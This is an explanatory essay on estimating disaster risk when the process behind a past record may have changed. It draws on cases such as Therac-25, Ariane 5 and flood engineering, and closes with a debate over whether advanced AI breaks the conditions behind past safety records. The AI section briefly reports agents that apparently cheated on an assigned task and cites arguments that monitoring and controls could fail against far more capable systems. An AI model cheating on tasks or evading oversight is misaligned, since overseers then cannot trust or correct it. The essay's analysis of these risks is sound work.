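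Sometimes only the users change. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. New operators couldn't type that fast, but some learned to with practice. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first accident, and about as many again by January 1987. If the accident rate had been constant, the chance of all six accidents falling in the second half of the treatments would have been one in 64. The treatment numbers are guesses, and a different fault caused some of the overdoses, so this is only weak evidence that the operators' growing skill made the machine more dangerous.

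According to Schäbe and Braband, engineers who want to use a past record as evidence need a similar and representative environment, an unchanged component, and complete records of failures and operating time. A version with a fixed bug usually counts as a different component. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) raises the same problem for AI systems, where each model update can invalidate earlier safety evidence.

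### Carrying part of a record over

IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that this is too strict, because a small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does. Discarding the whole record therefore wastes evidence. They suggest keeping part of it when engineers have good reason to think the new situation is no worse than the old one.

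Adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system should leave it at least as safe as before, provided the monitor causes no problems of its own. In that case, any input that makes the new system fail would also have made the old one fail.

The same program might also move to easier conditions. Imagine a self-driving car that fails once in a million trips on dry roads and ten times in a million on wet ones. If 40% of winter trips are wet, it fails 4.6 times per million trips in winter (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10). If only 20% of summer trips are wet, it should fail 2.8 times per million in summer. But this estimate includes only the conditions someone thought to list. If 1% of summer trips have a blinding low sun that is absent from the winter record, and the car fails on one in a thousand of those, the summer rate is about 12.8 per million.

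Engineers are therefore never certain that a new situation is no worse, and their remaining doubt can matter more than the old record. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) study this problem in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, using conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend and then calculate the worst result consistent with them, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate.

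Suppose an old system is known to fail on one demand in 10,000, and engineers are 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. In the worst case, the replacement's chance of failing on the next demand is about 10%, because the engineers' beliefs allow a 10% chance that it always fails. Testing would soon rule out that extreme, but until then the doubt adds about a thousand times as much to the worst-case estimate as the old failure rate does. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) similarly argues that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data.

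Reusing the old estimate can be unsafe even when engineers are certain that the new system is no worse. Suppose they think the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 10,000 demands or one in two. If they believe the same about the new system and it passes 100 tests, they can practically rule out the higher rate, which leaves an expected failure rate of about one in 10,000. But suppose the higher rate possible for the new system is only one in 100. A system with that rate would still pass all 100 tests 37% of the time, so the expected failure rate after the tests would be about one in 360, or 28 times the first estimate. Littlewood and colleagues warn that using the old system's distribution as the starting belief for the new one is optimistic for this reason, even though it looks cautious.

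Salako and colleagues apply the conservative method to a self-driving car that has driven in one city and is about to move to another. The company wants to be 95% confident that the car will cause less than one fatal accident per 100 million miles in the second city, roughly the rate for human drivers. It starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than that in each city, and 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. Without using the first city's record, it would need about 76 million miles without a fatal accident in the second. Their formula gives these results when it does use the record:

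| Miles without a fatal accident in the first city | Miles needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| 76 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

The record from the first city greatly reduces the driving needed in the second, but it never removes the need for a new record there. In the last row, more clean miles in the first city make the requirement stricter, which looks absurd. This happens because ten billion clean miles suggest that the car is almost perfect in the first city, and the company's stated beliefs don't rule out that such a car is dangerous in the second. The company could fix this by finding evidence that the car's safety in the two cities is linked and adding that belief to the calculation.

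Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, work through a similar example in which a car moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, and the engineers are 90% confident that summer is no worse. 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure then provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving adds less and less evidence. The car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates for future work.

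These calculations depend on a confidence figure that engineers must justify from their knowledge of the system. Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane 5 as a case where engineers wrongly believed that the new conditions were no more demanding. To justify that belief, someone would have needed to write down the highest horizontal velocity at which the software was safe and compare it with the planned trajectory. The inquiry board recommended this kind of check for all flight software and asked engineers to state every restriction on the use of their equipment.

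## Detecting a change of process and allowing for one in advance

Unlike the Ariane 5 engineers, most people who rely on a past record have no known limit to check. They can instead test new data for signs that the process has changed or, before any sign appears, adjust their estimate to allow for a possible change. Testing works well for events that happen every month, but it is usually too slow for disasters because the new data would have to come from more disasters.

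### Cumulative-sum tests

One odd observation is often just chance, so a good test adds up evidence over time. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. The analyst has to specify how the data behave now, how they would behave after the feared change, and how much evidence should set off an alarm. Each new observation x gets a score

ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

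where f₀(x) is the probability of x under the old process and f₁(x) is its probability under the new one. The score is positive if x fits the new process better. The analyst keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises the alarm when it reaches a threshold. Without the resets, years of normal data would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a change would first have to cancel.

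Suppose a bus company averages four breakdowns a month and worries about a rise to eight. If breakdowns are independent, a month with x breakdowns scores 0.69x − 4. The company adds up the scores and resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative. After months with five and three breakdowns, the total is zero. Months with seven, nine and eight then raise it to 0.9, 3.1 and 4.6, which sets off an alarm if the threshold is 4.6. Even the month with nine would be weak evidence by itself, since nine or more breakdowns would occur by chance about once in four years at the old average.

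A lower threshold detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, while the standard deviation stays at 1. The change is too small to see on a graph. CUSUM detects it 60 observations late with a threshold of 2, but lowering the threshold to 1 causes a false alarm at observation 112. The delay of 60 was lucky. For a threshold of 2, a standard approximation gives an average delay of roughly 240 observations if CUSUM's running total starts from zero, and a false alarm about every 1,000 observations.

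Xie and colleagues also give a limit that no test can beat. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is at least about

log(1/α)/D

where α is the rate of false alarms per observation and D is the average score of an observation after the change, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the bus company, D is about 1.5 a month. If it accepts one false alarm in 100 months, it should expect to wait about three months.

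### Change-point and regime-switching models

CUSUM requires the analyst to describe the new process in advance. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method for which the analyst needs to know less beforehand. The analyst supplies a type of distribution for the data, a prior belief about its parameters, and the chance of a change at each step. The method keeps a list of every possible time since the last change, with a probability for each. When a new observation arrives, it calculates how well each entry predicted it, using only the data since that supposed change. It then raises the probability of the entries that predicted well, sets aside some probability for a new change, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The output is a probability for each possible date of the last change and a forecast averaged over all of them.

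In a simplified example, a machine has averaged one fault a week for years. There is a 1% chance of a change in any week, and the average after a change could be anything, though the best guess is five. The machine then has six faults in one week. The probability of six faults is about 0.05% at the old rate and about 5.6% after a change. Weighting these probabilities by 99% and 1% gives a 52% chance that the process has changed, and the forecast for the following week rises from about one fault to 3.5. If the following week has five faults, the chance that the process has changed rises to 98%, but if it has only one, the chance falls to about 13%.

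Adams and MacKay tried the method on the dates of coal-mine explosions that killed ten or more men between 1851 and 1962. Around 1890, shortly after a new mine safety law in 1887, the rate fell from about three a year to about one. Here D is about 0.9 a year, so even an analyst who knew both rates and accepted one false alarm a century would have needed about five years to detect the change.

Regime-switching models assume that a process switches between a few states, or regimes. The economist James Hamilton popularized them in 1989 with a study of American recessions. The analyst chooses the number of states and uses the record to estimate how the data behave in each one and how often the process switches. Each day the model takes yesterday's probability for each state, adjusts it for the chance of a switch, and reweights it by how well today's observation fits that state. The output is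 the probability of each state today and a forecast that weights the states by their probabilities.

Suppose a model assumes that a market's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1% in calm periods and 3% in turbulent ones, with a 1% chance each day that a calm market turns turbulent and a 5% chance that a turbulent one turns calm. If the model's probability of turbulence was 5% yesterday, a 4% fall in prices today raises it to 96%. The probability can rise this quickly only because the record includes earlier turbulence, from which the analyst estimated the 3%. A model fitted only to Swiss franc data from the period when the floor was in place would have had no state for a franc without a floor.

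None of these methods can tell right away whether a change will last. Raman, Mishra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models*, a JPMorgan research agenda, that a drift detector does not show whether a shift is noise, a temporary state or a permanent break. Sometimes this becomes clear only in retrospect. A model can adapt too fast and discard relationships that still hold, or adapt too slowly and keep outdated ones.

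### Why disasters make poor alarms

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a disaster that used to happen once a century now happens once a decade. The chance of at least one disaster in the next ten years is 63% at the new rate and 9.5% at the old one. If one occurs in that decade, the chance that the rate has changed rises from 10% to about 42%, by Bayes's rule. If none occurs, it falls only to about 4%. So even a disaster in the first ten years would leave the old rate slightly more likely than the new one. A second decade with a disaster would raise the chance of a change to 83%.

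The limit on detection delay gives an even worse result in this example, where D is 0.14 a year. An agency that accepts one false alarm in 1,000 years would have to wait about 49 years on average after the change, during which it should expect about five disasters. If it accepted one false alarm a century, it would still wait about 33 years. And if a disaster destroys the thing at risk, such as a bank or a civilisation, no later disasters can be counted.

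Analysts therefore need to watch something more frequent than the disaster. If there are 30 near misses for every disaster, both before and after the change, near misses rise from 0.3 to 3 a year, and the minimum delay falls from 49 years to about 20 months. Oklahoma's small earthquakes gave this kind of warning before the larger ones.

Counting near misses does not help if the new danger produces none. The software that destroyed Ariane 5 had given no trouble on Ariane 4, and the franc moved less as the pressure on its floor grew. Measuring the causes of the danger is safer. Examples are the volume of water that companies pump underground, the euros that a central bank has to buy, and the share of mortgages without documents. All three were rising before the damage came. However, choosing what to measure requires an understanding of how the process works, which no detection method can supply.

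### Adding the chance of a change to the estimate

A forecaster who suspects that the process might change can include this in the estimate from the start. The law of total probability gives

P(disaster) = (1 − c) × p₀ + c × p₁

where c is the chance that the process has changed, p₀ is the risk if it has not, and p₁ is the risk if it has. Take a system whose record implies a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. If there is a 2% chance that the process has changed, and the yearly risk after a change would be 20%, the total is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.41%. That is about 41 times the figure from the record.

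Nearly all of this total comes from the second term. If further study showed that the old risk was zero, the total would fall only to 0.40%, whereas halving the chance of a change would nearly halve the total. Researchers who want a better estimate should therefore study c and p₁ instead of refining p₀, though p₀ is usually the easiest of the three to measure.

The danger can also grow during a quiet period. If there is a 2% chance of a lasting change every year, then after nine years without a disaster the chance that the process has changed is about 9%, and the risk of a disaster in the tenth year is about 1.8%. Each quiet year is some evidence against a change, but in the early years it lowers the probability of a change by less than the next year's 2% chance raises it.

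The formula's weakness is that anyone can make a risk look large by inventing a change. A defensible value of c needs an identifiable reason to think that a condition behind the record has changed or will change. There was such a reason to expect the Swiss franc's floor to end, because other central banks had abandoned similar policies and this one was becoming more expensive to maintain. Past cases of the same kind of change can give a rough value for c. Older records can sometimes give p₁ or the size of the loss. For the franc, the exchange rate of August 2011, before the floor was introduced, gave an estimate of the loss.

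### When the estimate comes from an argument

Some estimates of very low risks come from scientific arguments instead of counts, and these arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same formula to them. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). For example, a report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader might think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The reader's total risk estimate is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

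Ord and colleagues think that a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that leading ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Careful experts also make large mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

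Ord and colleagues accept the possible objection that a flawed argument might just as well have overstated the risk, except when the estimate is extremely low. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher. Doubt about the argument would lower an estimate near 100% and hardly change one near 10%.

Their reply is sound, but the size of the correction depends on P(X|not A), which is mostly guesswork. A flaw in a safety argument only returns readers to what they would have believed without the argument. A report with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed can therefore lower a reader's original estimate by a factor of at most about 1,000. Someone who already put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion would end up with an estimate well below one in a million.

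Independent arguments can reduce the estimate further. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the same example, the total falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for combining arguments in this way. The study argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that they would probably lose their electric charge only if they could also evaporate, and that stable ones would already have destroyed old stars.

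They still thought the study left too much risk. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the chance of a flawed argument was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They found no good argument for a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without harm, which was very probable under either estimate.

### Changes that lower the risk

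For common events, uncertainty about the process means that the true risk could be either higher or lower than the estimate. In April 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic closed businesses, American unemployment rose to almost 15%. In earlier recessions more people had defaulted on their loans when unemployment rose, so banks set aside more than $110 billion for bad loans in the first half of the year. But the government sent cash to most households, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and let people postpone payments on student loans and most mortgages. Bankruptcy filings fell from about 775,000 in 2019 to 544,000 in 2020. The share of credit-card debt that was overdue fell from about 2.7% in early 2020 to 1.6% in mid-2021, and banks moved some of the reserved money back into profit.

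Some of the improvement arose because lenders usually recorded borrowers whose payments were on hold as up to date, so the data understated how many people would have struggled without help. When the support ended, overdue card debt began to rise again and passed its old level. A bank that refitted its model to data from 2020 and 2021 would have replaced an estimate that was too high with one that was too low.

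This does not weaken the case for raising very low estimates. In the earlier example, with a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, if there were also a 2% chance that some change had made the system perfectly safe, that would lower the total by only 2 in a million, whereas the harmful change adds 4,000 in a million. When the recorded risk is 10% or 50%, a change for the better can lower it by much more.

### Uncertainty about the spread

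Even if a process has not changed, not knowing how widely its outcomes vary should raise the probability we assign to extreme ones. The economist Martin Weitzman built on this point in his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

If a quantity follows a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation, the chance that it exceeds the mean by more than five standard deviations is about one in 3.5 million. Now suppose an analyst knows the mean but has to estimate the standard deviation from ten observations, with no other information about it. The true standard deviation might be twice the estimate, which would make such an outcome far more common. Averaging over all possible values of the standard deviation gives Student's t distribution, and the chance of exceeding the mean by more than five estimated standard deviations becomes about one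 in 3,700. The chance of exceeding it by more than ten is roughly one in a million, compared with about one in 10²³ for the bell curve.

The far tail of the averaged distribution follows a power law, even though each curve in the average is a bell curve. More data make the tail thinner, but after a change of process only the observations since the change are clearly relevant, which excludes most of the data. This is why forecasts in Adams and MacKay's tests became less certain immediately after each change.

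Weitzman combined these thick tails with a common assumption in economics, that the harm from losing more grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. Under the result, which he called the dismal theorem, the expected harm from climate change is infinite and society should give up almost everything to avoid it.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is thick enough and the harm from losing the last bit of consumption has no upper limit. People's behaviour contradicts the second condition, since they accept small risks of death for modest benefits such as a quicker journey. If the harm has a limit, the expected loss is finite and depends heavily on where the limit is, as Weitzman accepted. The thick tail also depends on treating enormous values of the spread as possible, which knowledge of the physics may rule out. These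 are good reasons to reject an infinite willingness to pay, but an estimate based on few relevant observations still needs a thicker tail than the best-fitting bell curve has.

### Stress tests

Banks and regulators often estimate what a particular disaster would cost without estimating its probability. In a stress test, the analyst specifies a scenario, such as a deep recession, works out the losses on each kind of asset, and checks whether the bank would survive. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a scenario in which unemployment averaged 10.3% the next year, slightly above the 10% at which it actually peaked. They estimated losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten of the companies to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital.

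A stress test can include events that are missing from the record, but only if somebody thinks of them and takes them seriously, which Fannie Mae failed to do with its mild house-price scenario. In a reverse stress test, a bank assumes that it has failed and looks for what could have caused the failure, which makes it harder to choose a comfortable scenario. For Long-Term Capital Management, any loss of about 4% on its assets would have been enough, whatever the cause. A stress test gives the size of a loss but not its probability, so a decision-maker who has to compare the loss with other dangers still needs some estimate of c.

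### The case for keeping stationarity

Water engineers have argued about whether to assume stationarity at all since 2008, when Milly, Betancourt and colleagues urged them in *Stationarity is dead* to stop using it as their default. Engineers had designed dams, drains and flood walls from old river measurements, but climate change was altering rainfall and river flow. Milly and colleagues estimated that the world spent more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it on works meant to last for decades.

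Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, reply that stationarity is a property of models, and that even a model with a trend needs a stationary part to describe the random variation around the trend. They add that a non-stationary model needs a formula for how the averages or other statistics change over time. If the change is unpredictable, the right response is a stationary model with more uncertainty. For example, if a river's flow varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 30, and the mean varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 40, the flow as a whole is stationary with a standard deviation of 50 (√(30² + 40²)).

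The mathematics is correct, but it helps an engineer less if the mean shifts once and stays there. A record from before the shift would show a standard deviation of 30 and no sign of the other 40. This is the peso problem again, and any estimate of the extra uncertainty would have to come from outside the data.

Their more practical argument is that fitting a trend can correct a bias but can also reduce accuracy, because it adds another quantity to estimate. Suppose an engineer has 50 years of independent flood peaks with a standard deviation of 100 cubic metres per second and wants to know the average peak 50 years from now. If there is no trend, the simple average has a standard error of 14. Fitting a straight line and extending it gives a standard error of 75. By the usual measure, mean squared error, the line is better only if the true trend is greater than about 1 cubic metre per second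 a year. Below that, ignoring a real trend gives a more accurate estimate on average, which helps explain why forecasts of no change are often hard to improve on.

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, found a similar problem when they re-examined three published studies of American rivers and added proper margins of error. When a trend comes only from fitting the data, uncertainty about its form can cancel any gain in accuracy, and a wrong form can give physically absurd results. They recommend using a trend only where there is a well-defined mechanism for it, and otherwise keeping a stationary model and allowing for the tendency of wet years to follow wet years, which can look like a trend.

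The same example also shows why Milly and colleagues were worried. If the true trend is 1.5 cubic metres per second a year, ignoring it makes the forecast about 110 cubic metres per second too low. Yet an ordinary significance test on the 50-year record would detect that trend only about a third of the time. A trend can therefore be large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues stress this danger in their reply, *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015). They argue that physics gives a reason to expect change even where river records do not yet show it, because a warmer atmosphere holds more water.

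By then the two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Milly and colleagues accept that every model needs a stationary random part, that climate projections are uncertain, and that nobody has found a replacement for stationarity. They also point out that critics who widen the uncertainty for the future because of climate change are already assuming that the process has changed. They suggest that planners who can't yet attach probabilities to climate projections use extreme scenarios to find out where a system would fail, as banks do in stress tests.

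The main remaining disagreement is over what to do when the cause of a change is known but its size is not. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would use projections only if they are reliable, while Milly and colleagues answer that no model is perfectly reliable and that ignoring a known cause is also a choice. Milly and colleagues have the better argument here, because leaving out a change amounts to estimating it at zero. Their critics are right, though, that a trend fitted to a short record is a poor way to estimate the change. An engineer can avoid both errors by taking the direction of the change from the physics, giving its size a wide range, and averaging the flood risk over that range.

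Official practice is moving slowly in this direction. The UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* reports that British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all assume stationarity, and that only average sea level is routinely treated as changing. Atlas 14, the rainfall standard that engineers use in the United States, also assumes a stationary climate (*Projected changes in rare extreme precipitation design values in the United States*). NOAA, the federal weather agency, has been preparing a replacement, Atlas 15. A pilot version for Montana had one volume based on past data and observed trends and another that used climate models to project future rainfall. The plan for the full release (NOAA, 2025) had only one volume, which would use a non-stationary method but give estimates for the present day.

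## Whether advanced AI breaks the conditions behind past records

Like the water engineers who expect climate change to bring heavier rain, many people who worry about advanced AI, meaning systems that could do most intellectual work better than people can, argue from causes instead of counts. Their argument has three premises:

1. No technology has ended humanity, and the AI in use so far has done limited harm. Both records arose under certain conditions. People were the most capable agents, tools did not pursue goals, societies adopted new technology slowly, and failures were local and recoverable.
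2. Advanced AI would remove at least one of these conditions.
3. Once a condition that a record depended on is gone, the record no longer limits how high the risk could be.

If the premises are true, neither record puts an upper bound on the risk from advanced AI, but this does not show that the risk is high. Advanced AI could remove a condition without causing a disaster, just as the Swiss franc's floor could have ended harmlessly.

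### What the clean records can prove

The longest reassuring record is humanity's own survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use it to put an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of. If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Our species is at least 200,000 years old. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, it would have had only about one chance in a million of lasting that long, so they treat any higher risk as almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so they think the true risk is probably lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 figure to 1 in 870,000.

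They checked these figures against other species. The highest extinction rate they cite for a typical mammal is about 1 in 560,000 a year, well within the bounds based on 200,000 years. They also tested for survivor selection and found that it could distort the result badly only if intelligent observers had almost no chance of appearing early.

The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. It leaves out man-made risks because, as Ord has explained, people have had nuclear weapons for only a few decades, so 200,000 years without a nuclear war is hardly evidence about nuclear war. John F. Kennedy put the odds of one during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound of 1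 in 14,000. Applied to only the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.7% a year, some 500 times higher than 1 in 14,000.

The record of technology in general is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, even if the underlying process hasn't changed. Suppose history contains 100 major inventions, none of which ended humanity. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that the next one will. Most of these inventions, such as the printing press, could hardly have killed everyone, so the number of relevant trials is much smaller and the bound is higher.

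The record for AI is even shorter, because the public has used chatbots on a large scale only since the end of 2022. Billions of conversations are good evidence about everyday harms from the products people were using. But those conversations are not independent trials, and companies keep replacing the models, which would disqualify the record under the usual rules for reusing software. The record may also be incomplete. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that AI incidents may go unreported, and gives as examples a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

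### Would advanced AI remove any of the conditions?

People disagree most about the second premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use past technologies such as electricity and the internet as the reference class for AI. Those technologies changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduced their view as the claim that AI is close enough to past technologies "that we have a road map to deal with it".

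The best-known opponents of *AI as Normal Technology* are at the AI Futures Project, the research group that published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes people at virtually every task within about two years. The group answers the essay point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unfair to compare AI systems with people working without AI when judging whether people will remain the most capable agents. People have always used tools to extend their abilities, so the comparison should be with people who also have AI. They admit that this does not help in chess, where a person can hardly improve on the machine's moves, but they predicted in 2025 that few real tasks would be like chess. Their examples of tasks unlike chess were forecasting world events and persuading people to act against their own interests, where they thought trained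 people were already close to the limit set by chance.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason for forecasting ability to be limited to the human level. The standard in political forecasting has already risen from professional pundits to the "superforecasters" identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, and then to teams of superforecasters with software. The group compares assuming a human-level limit to seeing that the fastest person runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. This is a good argument against such a limit, but it doesn't show how far above the human level AI will get.

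But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, so their case does not depend on a ceiling on capability. They focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, and think people can keep very capable systems from gaining too much of it by restricting their access and monitoring what they do. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, objects that their view seems to allow for human-level AI within decades, which would hardly be a normal technology. Their view also implies that people stay in charge only as long as they keep working at it. That is a weaker basis for a bound than a law of nature, because people can stop, as the Swiss National Bank did when it abandoned its exchange-rate floor.

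The second condition, that tools do not pursue goals, has already weakened. AI agents are programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal they are given. In May 2026 Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system for $917. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, in a newsletter also called *AI as Normal Technology*, criticized the announcement because the "single prompt" behind the system ran to thousands of lines and Google had not released the code. But they agreed there was mounting evidence that agents can work almost on their own for very long periods on some tasks. They also noted that the agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, and that Google then added safeguards and tried again.

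Cheating on an assigned task is very different from having goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and other controls should work on systems close to the human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable ones. It compares the problem to espionage, where an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that some of its employees are working for the other side. Anthropic, an AI developer, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

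Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest historical evidence is on the speed of adoption. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of testing had to be safe enough to justify a larger one. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. All these numbers could be right, since many people can use a tool for only a few minutes a week, but they are old by the standards of this field.

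The prediction of slow change had held up well for the economy as a whole by May 2026, when the journalist Derek Thompson found that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed easy to automate. But one fast adopter may be enough to cause a disaster, and the AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace. AI companies, for example, can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accept a similar point about criminals, who can use AI to attack organizations that have not yet adopted it. Slow adoption therefore protects jobs better than it protects against disasters. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even a slow change can differ in kind from earlier ones.

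It is harder to judge whether failures will stay local and recoverable. Kapoor and Narayanan take their evidence from computer security. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders caught up through better testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and they want schools, hospitals and power grids to get the same kind of investment.

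The worms were not local, but people recovered from them. But recovery depends on people being able to respond, so if the first condition fails, this one could fail too. Many people also use the same AI model, so one fault can more easily affect all of them, just as the same design error affected both of Ariane 5's guidance units. In 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company could fix this by taking Grok offline. Thompson worries about dangers that developers don't foresee, and Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

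The second premise is true if at least one of the four conditions fails. Suppose someone gives each condition a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). If the conditions would all fail together or not at all, the chance is 30%. The conditions are connected but not identical, so that person's estimate should fall between these two figures.

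Narayanan and Kapoor have also become clearer about when their view would stop applying. In 2025 they argued that the effects of AI would be slow even if AI research sped up without limit. Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, then announced a research organization whose work will include looking for early signs of it. In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They still expect institutions to limit how fast society changes.

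Both sides therefore see the same structural reason why the old conditions may fail. They disagree about how likely that is and how much the rest of the world would slow it down. The second premise is plausible, but nobody has established it.

### How much of an old record survives

The franc's floor and Ariane 5 make the third premise hard to deny. But part of an old record can still be useful after a change, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show. If natural disease now had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, their bounds imply that modern conditions such as air travel must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870. Epidemiologists can discuss whether such an increase is believable because they know roughly how travel affects epidemics. But nobody knows how the risks of technology would change if people were no longer the most capable agents.

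If someone is 90% sure that advanced AI is no more dangerous than earlier inventions, but has no idea how dangerous it is otherwise, the conservative method for reused software gives a worst-case risk of at least 10%, however clean the record of earlier inventions is. Evidence about AI itself could greatly lower that figure.

A record also depends on a condition only if the record would have been different without that condition. Nuclear weapons made possible a failure that was neither local nor recoverable, and humanity has survived so far. So losing one condition need not be fatal, although the record since 1945 is too short to prove much.

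The record looks much worse if AI is compared with new competitors instead of new inventions. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that our ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction, and *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* compares human-like AI to the Neanderthals. But Neanderthals did not build their competitors, and could not test them or refuse to release them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison because they think AI should not be treated as something like a separate species. People's choice of reference class mostly reflects what they already believe about AI.

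In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI risk has no useful reference class. They use past technologies to predict how quickly people will adopt AI, but not to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. They give the lack of a reference class as a reason to distrust alarming probabilities, but it is equally a reason to distrust a reassuring bound taken from the history of technology.

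### Alarms that came to nothing

Sceptics can also point to repeated warnings about AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of alarm each year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. The causes of the September 2026 wave were a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the public resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

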